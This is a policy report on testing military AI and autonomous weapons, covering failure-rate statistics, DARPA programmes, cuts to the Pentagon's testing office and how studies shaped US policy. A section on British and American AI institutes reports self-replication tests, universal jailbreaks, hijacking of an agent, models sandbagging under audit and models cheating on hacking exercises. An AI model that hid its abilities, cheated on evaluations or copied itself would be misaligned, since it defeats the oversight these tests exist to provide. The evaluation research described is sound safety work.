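chance of no mistakes in n trials = (1 − p)ⁿ

Testers ask how large p could be before a clean record became surprising, and usually take "surprising" to mean a chance below 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when p is small:

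95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a drone completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below about 1%. To show that the rate is probably below about 1 in 10,000, they need 30,000 trials without a failure. If an army fielded the drone after 300 trials and used it 50,000 times, the drone could fail 500 times and still be consistent with the test results.

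One mistake raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, or 1.6% for 300 trials. Engineers may find and fix the cause, but the repair changes the drone slightly, so a cautious tester would restart the count.

Live tests of expensive weapons use far fewer trials. If a missile works in all 12 of its test shots, the exact upper limit on its failure rate is 22%. Engineers narrow the range by testing single components, using what they know about similar missiles and running computer simulations. A simulator can run 30,000 trials overnight, but the resulting limit applies to the real weapon only as far as the simulated smoke, glare and radar echoes match real ones.

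### Why the result may not hold in a war

The calculation assumes that future uses will resemble the trials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone makes a mistake in 0.1% of cases in clear air and 5% in smoke. Only 1% of the trials involve smoke, but 40% of the uses in a war do:

failure rate in testing = 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.15%

failure rate in the war = 0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 5% ≈ 2.1%

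The drone hasn't changed, but it fails about 14 times as often. It had a 64% chance of completing 300 trials without a mistake, so the testers would probably have had no warning.

Enemies are a worse problem than smoke because they can look for images that the drone misreads. Suppose the drone misreads one image in a million. A random test of 30,000 images has about a 3% chance of including one that it misreads. But an enemy who finds such an image can paint it on every truck, and the drone's failure rate against those trucks will then be close to 100%, whatever the test found.

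Software updates weaken the inference too. Testers can reasonably keep most of their old results after a change to the map display, but retraining a neural network can alter its answers anywhere, including in cases it used to get right. The old results may therefore not apply to the retrained network. Armies want to update drones every few weeks because the enemy keeps adapting, which leaves little time for thousands of new trials.

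Testers can also overcount their independent trials. If they run 30 scenes ten times each, and the scene nearly always determines the result, they have about 30 independent trials, not 300, and an upper limit of 10% on the failure rate.

### Proofs and searches for failure

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, has paid for several attempts to learn more than is possible by counting trials. Its Assured Autonomy programme, which began in 2017, funded research into ways to keep checking machines that learn, both during design and in operation.

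DARPA helped to fund Marabou, a program that checks neural networks by mathematical proof. It takes a question such as "can any input in this range make the aircraft turn towards the other one?" and either finds such an input or proves that none exists. A proof covers every input in the range, so the 3 ÷ n limit doesn't apply. But the method works only for networks far smaller than a modern language model, and only for properties that someone can write as equations, which nobody has done for "looks like a school bus".

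A second approach is to search for failures deliberately. In 2020 Daniel Fremont and colleagues, with support from the programme, examined an experimental Boeing system that used a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. They varied conditions such as the time of day and the weather in a flight simulator, and used software to search for combinations that made the aircraft stray. They found several, including some in which the aircraft left the runway. They then traced the causes and retrained the network, which removed several of the failures and improved its overall performance.

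This is one of the clearest results of publicly funded testing, because it exposed specific faults and led to a better system. The software chose hard cases on purpose, so the share of simulated runs that went wrong is not a failure rate and is almost no help in estimating how often the aircraft would stray on ordinary days.

### SABER and attacks on battlefield AI

Researchers have nearly always demonstrated attacks like the altered panda picture and the stickers on stop signs in a laboratory or another controlled setting. According to DARPA's *SABER*, a description of its programme on the security of battlefield AI, nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings, and the risks to fielded systems "remain largely unknown". There is therefore little evidence that a few stickers would disable an army's drones, or that the drones are safe.

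SABER is meant to create a permanent "red team" that attacks the Pentagon's own autonomous vehicles and aircraft before an enemy does. It focuses on systems the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. It is interested in attacks such as slipping false examples into training data, placing misleading patterns on real objects and stealing a copy of the model. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the programme, told DARPA that there was no well-developed way to assess how vulnerable deployed battlefield AI is to such attacks. He was particularly concerned about enemies who combine several kinds of attack.

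The planned tests are more realistic than most academic ones. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team will attack a ground vehicle that has colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a drone that has colour and thermal cameras. A painted pattern that fools a camera may not fool lidar, so the attackers have to consider several sensors. They will also receive different amounts of information about the systems, and comparing the results should show how much protection secrecy gives. This matters because an enemy may capture a drone and take it apart.

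SABER would succeed if it produced a list of attacks that work and some idea of the resources each one requires. A red team that finds no working attacks proves much less, since it may have been less skilled or less patient than a foreign intelligence service.

### ASIMOV and the measurement of ethical difficulty

ASIMOV, another DARPA programme, is exploring whether testers can measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle situations of that difficulty (DARPA, 2024). Its contractors are developing software, not weapons. The software generates many variations of a virtual scenario, from easy to hard. An easy one might be a lone tank in a desert. The scenario would be harder if the tank were beside an ambulance, and harder still if the tank's crew might be surrendering.

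Measuring difficulty separately would fix a weakness in ordinary test scores. A weapon that gets 99% of cases right may have faced only easy cases, such as lone tanks. If testers could grade cases by difficulty, they could report how difficult the cases became before the weapon started making unacceptable choices.

A benchmark is hard to score when experienced officers and lawyers can disagree about the right answer, such as whether a strike beside an ambulance is justified. Its designers must choose one answer or find a way to score the disagreement. DARPA's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible", but he thought the work would at least help specialists agree on what to measure.

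Three of the seven ASIMOV contracts that DARPA awarded went to Lockheed Martin, Saab, and the research arm of RTX. All three companies make weapons. Their engineers know what a machine can sense, but they are helping to develop a benchmark that their employers' products may one day have to pass. DARPA has an advisory group on ethics and law and plans to make the work public, so outsiders should be able to see whether the benchmark is too easy.

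Published budgets for these programmes are scarce. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024) reports that one ASIMOV contractor, CoVar, received $8 million. The other six contracts may be larger or smaller, so multiplying $8 million by seven would not give a reliable total.

### The Pentagon's testing office

DARPA develops methods, but most decisions about a particular weapon depend on operational testing, in which ordinary users try the weapon in realistic conditions before the armed forces field it. The services run these tests, and the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves their plans for major weapons, observes the tests and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress.

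Congress created the office in 1983 after several scandals. Troops in Vietnam had received M16 rifles that jammed. The Army was also buying the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun that did so badly in tests that the Pentagon cancelled it in 1985. After a dispute over whether the Army had misled lawmakers about the Bradley fighting vehicle, Congress made the office responsible for live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle to see how an attack would affect it and its crew. In each case, the people buying the weapon had reasons to want good results, and lawmakers wanted it judged by someone with no stake in them.

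On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. In the memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He ended the office's contractor support within a week, replaced its leader and predicted savings of more than $300 million a year.

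Estimates of the cut vary, but on each of these counts the office lost more than half its staff. It lost 76% of its 126 authorised civilian posts. Only 106 of those posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so the loss of occupied posts was about 72%. A defence official preferred "more than 50%", a figure that includes military staff and starts from the 94 people who, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), worked there before the order. The two news reports give different figures for how many people the office had.

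### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, studied the effects between January and June 2026. Its report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), includes the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the testing office.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
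| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column adds up to 89 rather than 126, probably because it omits units the office closed. By January 2026 the office had regained 15 posts, most of them in space and cyber. Land warfare had regained one, bringing it to about a quarter of its original posts, at a time when armies were buying large numbers of ground robots and small drones.

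The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 weapons programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its attention. Even so, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to almost six, and was still nearly four after the number of posts partly recovered.

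Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the contractor that stored it had to stop work, and they had fewer secure rooms for examining classified programmes. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that the staff lacked expertise in electronic warfare. This is a particular problem for autonomous weapons because jamming is one of the most likely ways for an enemy to interfere with them.

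The office follows few of the weapons that the Pentagon is developing fastest. In February 2026 it was following only 15 of roughly 110 projects on the "middle tier" route, which skips many of the usual steps in buying a weapon. Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to follow more of them. Staff feared that the services would use this route to avoid testing requirements, although GAO did not report that any had.

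GAO's evidence is limited because the warnings about risk come largely from employees whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and the auditors confirmed no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. The lack of a confirmed case is only slightly reassuring, though, because the staff were worried about undocumented faults, and an office with fewer testers will document fewer faults regardless of the weapons' quality.

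### Is slower testing also dangerous?

Hegseth's best argument is about speed. In a November 2025 speech, he said that the department meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". A weapon that arrives five years late protects nobody during those years, and long delays do occur. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, a Military.com article, reports GAO's finding that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first usable capability.

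GAO also criticised the Pentagon's testing policies in December 2025, finding that they did not consistently require programmes to involve testers early, test repeatedly or collect regular comments from users. GAO reported that the department agreed with seven of its 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. These reforms could speed up delivery because a fault is much cheaper to fix in a prototype than in a finished fleet. They also need more involvement from testers, so the case for faster testing doesn't justify removing most of the independent testers.

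The department had little published analysis to support its decision. Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress complained in a letter that it had provided no justification by May 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also wrote that none of GAO's 13 recommendations had been carried out by August. These lawmakers oppose the cuts, but GAO also found that the justification was missing.

### The budget and the missing reports

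The letter and several news reports say that the reorganisation cut the office's budget by almost 80%. The Pentagon's accounts tell a different story. Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), published under the department's new name, gives these figures for the operational testing account:

- 2025, actual: $348.7 million
- 2026, enacted by Congress: $336.1 million
- 2027, requested: $112.4 million

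Spending authority therefore fell by less than 4% in 2026. According to ArcaMax, Congress provided about $18 million more than the White House had requested and expressed concern about the loss of staff. The proposed cut for 2027 is much larger, about 67%. Even that would leave the account only $236 million below its 2025 level. Hegseth predicted savings of $300 million a year, though he may have been counting savings elsewhere.

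In the 2026 defence authorization act, Congress also told the secretary to request enough money for the testing director to do the job. A request for a third of the previous budget is hard to reconcile with that instruction unless the department can show that the remaining work costs that much less.

By the end of July 2026 the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from public view on its website. An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a detailed picture of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That worry is reasonable, because software can now search decades of reports in minutes, but removing reports that anyone could already have copied does little to keep them from a foreign intelligence service. The law also requires an unclassified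 version. POGO, a watchdog group that opposes the removal, found in mid-August that the files were still on the site but no longer linked, and posted its own copies.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would also make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", the Arms Control Association reports. This is the right test, since a fixed set of trials leaves out an enemy who adapts. It is also expensive, because a second team has to keep inventing new attacks, and the proposed budget would make that difficult.

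### What the British and American AI institutes test

A missile has a known purpose, but a general-purpose AI model can do anything from writing code to advising a terrorist, so testers have to choose which abilities to test. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for help with chemical and biological weapons, hacking, the ability to act independently and signs that people could lose control of them. It also tries to get past their safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and concentrates on risks to national security such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Commerce Department renamed it in 2025, dropping "safety" from the title. Both have relied largely on companies' voluntary cooperation to test models before release.

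RepliBench, which the British institute published in April 2025, tests for one loss-of-control scenario, in which a model spreads without permission. The model would have to obtain money and computing power, copy its own weights and keep running on new machines. The institute built 20 groups of tasks around these steps. The best of five models had at least an even chance of success on 15 of the groups, but it struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

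The scoring matters here, because RepliBench counted a success if the model managed a task at least once in ten attempts:

chance of at least one success in ten = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A model that succeeds on only 6.7% of attempts scores 50% on this measure. The measure is sensible for assessing a danger, since an escaping program could keep trying, but it would greatly overstate a weapon's reliability. In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

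Safeguards had improved too. According to the same report, the institute had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question, in every system it had tested. For questions about biological weapons, its experts needed about ten minutes to find one in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. For this kind of test, the time an expert needs is a better measure than a failure rate, because an attacker does not pick questions at random. The increase is less reassuring than it sounds, since one person can spend seven hours finding a jailbreak and then share it with everyone.

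In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. The model was the first to complete all of them, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

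CAISI has run similar security tests. In 2025 it found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together let an attacker take control of the agent's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That September CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry, so it would be useful for a neutral laboratory to repeat the comparison, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

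### Models that behave differently under test

Unlike missiles, language models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, as Bengio's team warned. A model could deliberately underperform to seem less dangerous, which is called sandbagging. This would make test results an unreliable guide to future use even if the environment, the software and the enemy all stayed the same.

Researchers at the British institute and their partners tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues describe how one team trained several models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Retraining the models on a correct example of the task brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging,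 which made them look as if they were.

The models in the experiment sandbagged because people had trained them to, so the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary models sandbag. But it weakens any assurance based on a model's failure to do something dangerous in a test. If a model succeeds, that is still good evidence that it has the dangerous ability, unless it cheated. CAISI has also found cases of cheating, including models that looked up the answers to hacking exercises on the internet.

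### The Pentagon's own framework for AI models

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the 2026 defence authorization act, requires the Pentagon to create a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The department's chief digital and AI officer leads the team writing it, which is drawn from the armed services, the combatant commands and other offices. The framework must cover performance, documentation, testing procedures, security, ethical principles and how long an assessment remains valid. It must also match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the intended use.

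The law sets these deadlines:

- 1 June 2026: create the team.
- 1 January 2027: choose which organisations will lead on each kind of AI application.
- 1 June 2027: finish the framework.
- 1 January 2028: assess all "major" AI systems.
- 31 December 2030: close the team and pass its duties to a successor.

The secretary must brief Congress within 30 days of each of the first four steps. The framework must also cover how the department can use other agencies' assessments, which would let the department draw on CAISI's work instead of repeating it.

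The timetable is slow for this subject. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the first required assessments are due two years after the law passed, while companies release new models many times a year. By 2028 the department may well have replaced much of the software it was using when Congress voted. The useful part will therefore be the rules on when a new version needs a new assessment, which the law leaves to the team.

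A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and it is part of, or strongly affects, an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious harm. Systems used solely for research and testing don't count. The user threshold keeps the team from having to assess too many small office tools, but the number of users is a poor guide to danger. The requirement could cover a personnel system with 600 users but would not cover a program that helps 60 operators direct armed drones. Basumallik and colleagues make a similar point about the most powerful models, which the department may give to only a few people.

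Some of these smaller systems will go through the separate review for autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, and the team is free to apply its framework more widely. Congress could still close the gap by adding any system that selects targets or recommends the use of force, however few people operate it.

### What a test can settle

Testing can establish whether a particular drone makes confident mistakes, which an expert panel or a war game cannot. A panel can warn that neural networks make such mistakes, and players in a war game can explore what leaders might do after one. The engineers who tested the taxiing aircraft could identify the conditions that sent it off the runway and then check whether retraining had helped. A test can also prove an expert wrong within days, while it may be decades before anyone can score a forecast about a rare accident.

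Test results could improve the other methods too. RAND's war-game designers had to assume how autonomous forces would behave. A designer today could instead use measured error rates and reaction times, and find out whether the escalation still happens.

Testers can count only the failures they have defined. Two opposing air-defence systems could each pass every trial and still start a "flash war" by reacting to each other. To find that danger, testers would have to run both systems together, and no rival will lend its weapons. Allies could test their own systems together, which would at least show how machines built by different engineers respond to each other.

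## How the results have been used in national policy

A warning can prevent harm only if someone with authority acts on it. Governments tend to praise studies that recommend what they already planned to do, so a policy that matches an earlier report may not have been influenced by it. Establishing influence requires evidence of what officials did with each study.

### Four degrees of use

A government can use a study in four ways, each more demanding than the one before:

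- **Citation:** officials mention the study in a speech, strategy or hearing.
- **Wording:** they copy its terms or definitions into an official text.
- **Rule:** they turn one of its recommendations into a law or a binding policy.
- **Decision:** they buy, test, fund or cancel something differently because of it.

Anyone can compare documents to check whether a policy cites a study, uses its wording or adopts rules it proposed. It is much harder to establish that the study changed a decision, because that depends on what officials would have done without it. The best evidence is a statement from the people who decided, or a plan that they altered soon after reading the advice. Without either, outsiders can only infer influence from dates, similar ideas, or people who worked on both the study and the policy. These clues are often misleading, since two texts may agree because their writers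 read the same articles, and a minister may commission a study to justify a choice already made.

The public record also misses some influence. A classified briefing could change a weapon's design without leaving any trace that outsiders can find.

### Directive 3000.09 in 2012

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported the following week that the directive's guidelines were intended "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. Much of the directive therefore deals with testing, training and the design of controls.

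The best-known rule in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. Basumallik and colleagues quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, as explaining that this does not require a person to control the weapon manually. A commander could study an area, decide to send the weapon there and then let it operate on its own. Because the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, the rule is easy to apply to new weapons, but it is also hard to violate. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

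Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points. In the 2023 version of the directive, the steps are:

1. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon.
2. Before the armed forces use it in operations, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it again.

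Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review if there is an "urgent military need". Even with a waiver, lawyers must still check that the weapon is legal.

The directive exempts some weapons from senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or crewed vehicle against sudden or overwhelming attack. A new Patriot battery would probably qualify, although the Patriot has one of the worst documented records of shooting at friendly aircraft. The exemption is practical, since armies have used such defences for decades and may need them quickly. The directive's rules on design and testing still apply, but senior officials would not have to consider whether a crew with a minute to decide can exercise meaningful judgment.

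### Which studies influenced the directive?

The Defense Science Board finished its first study of autonomy in July 2012, four months before the directive appeared, but any influence on the directive is inferred from these dates and one shared idea. Both documents focus on who makes each decision. The board wanted designers to specify this, and the directive classifies weapons by whether a person or the machine selects the target. The directive's drafters could have had this idea on their own. The board's main complaint was that the department used too little autonomy, so its study is an unlikely source for a policy that adds two rounds of review.

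The Patriot investigations probably mattered more. The directive requires controls that trained operators can understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching it on and off, all of which address weaknesses that investigators found after the 2003 shootdowns. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the policy and later wrote about the shootdowns in *Army of None*. That connection is better evidence of influence than similar dates, though a book from 2018 can't establish what the drafters had in mind in 2012.

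Policy can also influence later studies. Scharre, the directive's main drafter, went on to speak to both the Science Board and RAND. If those researchers found the directive's approach sensible, one reason may be that he had explained it to them.

### The 2023 revision

In January 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the revised directive, which kept the core of the policy the same. The Pentagon attributed the update to advances in technology, changes in the department's structure and changes in the security environment, according to mtqnews' *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* (2023). Some revision was also necessary because the department's rules require it to renew or cancel directives after ten years.

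The new version requires weapons that use AI to follow the department's 2020 ethical principles. It also creates a working group to advise the senior reviewers and adds an exemption for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels from attack by other machines.

The Pentagon did not cite a study among its reasons for revising the directive. If research influenced the revision, it most plausibly did so through Michael Horowitz, who directed the office responsible for the revision and co-wrote the nine-country experiment on automation bias. But the directive had required training and understandable controls since 2012, so it is hard to identify a change that the experiment caused.

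The reference to the 2020 principles is much stronger evidence of influence, because readers can trace the principles through a series of official documents to the advisory board that proposed them.

### The Innovation Board and the 2020 principles

In 2018 Pentagon leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technology executives and academics that advised the secretary of defense, to propose ethical principles for military AI. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, who also led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The board consulted specialists, held public meetings for 15 months and published its proposal in October 2019. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted all five principles the following February:

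- **Responsible:** people exercise judgment and remain answerable for how they develop and use AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes steps to limit unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods.
- **Reliable:** each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety for them.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended consequences and switch the system off.

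The department changed some of the board's wording. The board had wanted the department to "avoid" unintended bias, but the department committed only to "minimize" it, which is more realistic and harder to violate. The board had also wanted people or automatic safeguards to be able to shut down a system that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The department shortened this to "unintended behavior". The shorter phrase still covers escalation, but the change removed the only explicit reference to it, and escalation was the danger that most worried the panels at RAND and UNIDIR.

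GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit, describes how later documents turned the principles into instructions. In May 2021 the deputy secretary reaffirmed the principles and set six priorities for what the department calls Responsible AI. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks and assigned them to particular offices. The 2023 directive applied the principles to weapons.

The Innovation Board's advice is the best-documented case of influence on Pentagon AI policy, affecting both its wording and its rules. There is much less evidence that the advice changed decisions. The public record contains no case of the department redesigning or rejecting a weapon because it was not governable, which would be convincing evidence of such a change.

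### The National Security Commission and Congress

The National Security Commission was better placed than most panels to influence the law. Congress had created it, and its reports came out at useful points in the yearly cycle of defence bills. It also supplied draft legislation with its recommendations, so a lawmaker who agreed with one could copy much of the text into a bill.

In 2020 the commission recommended that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report directly to the department's top leaders. Congress put this into the defense act that became law on 1 January 2021. The same act adopted a weaker form of the commission's proposal for a senior steering committee on emerging technology, allowing the defense secretary to create one but not requiring it.

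The change to the reporting line did not last. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office replaced the center in 2022 and at first reported to the deputy secretary. In August 2025, according to GAO, the department placed the office under the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts thought the move would sideline the office's work. Its acting second-in-command, Andrew Mapes, disagreed in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying that the new structure helped the office "to move much more quickly". The office may be faster now, but the commission had wanted it to have a direct line to the department's top leaders.

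The commission's influence on spending is less certain. It wanted large subsidies for American chip factories, and Congress funded them in 2022. But lawmakers had authorised them before the final report appeared, and a worldwide chip shortage had made them popular. The commission probably added support for a decision Congress was likely to make anyway.

The commission also proposed a commitment that only people would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The idea was older than the commission, since presidents had long insisted on controlling that decision themselves. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review included such a commitment, and Congress adopted a similar statement of policy in the defence act for 2025. The commission helped turn an assumption into a public promise, but crediting it with the policy would exaggerate its role.

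Its call for more work on testing has had less lasting effect, given the 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. Those cuts show that a recommendation has little protection unless Congress writes it into law.

### What Congress wants to know

Congress largely left Directive 3000.09 to the Pentagon for the directive's first decade. It has since passed three laws, which Basumallik and colleagues describe as parts of a gradual effort to learn how the Pentagon applies or changes the policy.

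| Defence act for | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Any change to the directive, with the reasons | In a briefing within 30 days |
| 2025 | Lethal autonomous weapons it has approved or deployed, including any that received a waiver | Every year through 2029 |
| 2026 | Each waiver, with the weapon, the reason and the expected duration | In writing within 30 days |

The notice of a waiver must be unclassified, though the department may add a classified annex. Without the notice, a committee might not learn that a weapon had skipped the review until the next yearly report, by which time troops could have been using it for months.

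The department still does not have to send a new notice if it extends a waiver beyond its expected end. Basumallik and colleagues warn that later yearly reports might also omit an old waiver, so an emergency exception could quietly become permanent. They suggest requiring updates whenever a waiver is extended or has no end date.

The reports also go to congressional committees, which may not publish them. Lawmakers could learn how many weapons passed review and how many skipped it, but neither figure measures how the weapons performed afterwards. If a department approves every weapon, the weapons may be excellent or the reviewers may be undemanding. To tell which, Congress would have to compare the approvals with test results and accident records.

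Other parts of the 2026 act restrict the department. One requires the secretary to send Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber-testing teams, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Congress passed this after the cuts to the testing office, so the two are probably connected. Another requires the department, when it sets AI security rules for contractors, to weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development.

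### Writing the review into law

The directive is the department's own policy, so an administration can change it without a vote in Congress. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says the new version must keep up with AI and "respect the chain of command". It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. If it did, the 2024 act gave it another 30 days to explain the changes to Congress.

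The memorandum also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and the guidance issued under it. That guidance had prohibited agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Congress's policy statement on the subject remains, but it is weaker than a prohibition.

Both armed services committees proposed new rules that month. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's proposal would write the directive's review process into law and specify what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would have to record which targets it selected and why, and give operators enough information to monitor it. The proposal would also ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

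The committee wants the Pentagon to build more autonomous weapons and keep tighter control over them. In the same text, it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. This position is close to what the National Security Commission recommended.

The House committee's looser proposal would give the department a year to update its policy and would require procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. Investigators would then know whose decisions to examine after an accident. The procedures would do more to establish responsibility than to prevent accidents, because an identified commander could still misunderstand the machine.

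The Senate text does not mention the directive's waivers, so Basumallik and colleagues think it is unclear whether the department could still use them. A court or a future secretary might interpret the omission either way, so Congress should settle the question before it passes the bill. Basumallik and colleagues also suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, which would force lawmakers to revisit them. That would reduce the risk of outdated law, but if Congress missed the deadline, there would be no statutory rules.

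The influence of research on these texts can only be inferred. Accident investigators need target records and reports of near misses, and testing against an enemy who adapts is similar to the Science Board's proposal for red teams. The immediate cause was probably political. The directive had become prominent in February, in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over contract terms. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) also describes public disagreements between Congress and the department over the past year. Senator Mark Kelly's amendment in the Senate bill would ensure that people "retain authority over lethal use of force", according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

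The House committee approved its bill late on 4 June, after heated debates about the war with Iran and Pentagon purchasing, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). None of the proposals had become law by 8 December. The Senate wanted to combine the defence bill with other legislation, including temporary government funding, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, but the House's version left that funding out.

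The House version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also has sections on who advises the department. One would change the role of JASON, and another would write a Science, Technology, and Innovation Board into law. A third section concerns the availability of the testing office's annual reports, which suggests that lawmakers noticed when the office took them off its website.

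### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. Basumallik and colleagues quote its claims that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend, so imperfect alignment is a cause of AI accidents. Hegseth's strategy is to accept more of that risk in exchange for speed.

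The strategy is the clearest evidence that years of warnings did not make the department more cautious. The department's own advisers had called testing methods immature and neural networks hard to certify, and no public study showed that these problems had been solved by 2026. Officials may have read the warnings and decided that falling behind was the greater risk.

The strategy also changed the meaning of "Responsible AI." According to GAO, it now means using models without supplier restrictions on lawful military use, and the department is to treat a model's objectivity as a main criterion when buying one. The new condition limits what suppliers may forbid, whereas the original principles covered the department's requirements for itself. Someone searching official documents for the term could easily miss this change.

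### The case for speed

The department has a serious argument against delay. The White House memorandum says that earlier administrations slowed AI down with unnecessary bureaucracy while rivals used it with little human oversight. The White House expects AI to protect American troops and make attacks more precise, which could spare civilians. If that is right, delay also leads to deaths, and judging a safety review only by the accidents it prevents leaves those deaths out.

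Small drones change quickly, and troops without a defence against them may die while officials complete paperwork. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The new command for autonomous warfare is similarly supposed to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

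Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on five quantities. Suppose that extra testing takes t months and lowers the chance of a serious failure from p to q. If such a failure would kill H people, and having the system sooner would save L lives a month, then testing saves more lives when:

(p − q) × H > L × t

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three months of testing would reduce the chance of a failure that kills 50 people from 10% to 2%, preventing four expected deaths. Waiting for the tests would be slightly better if the system would save one life a month, because the delay would lose three lives, but much worse if it would save ten a month, because the delay would lose 30.

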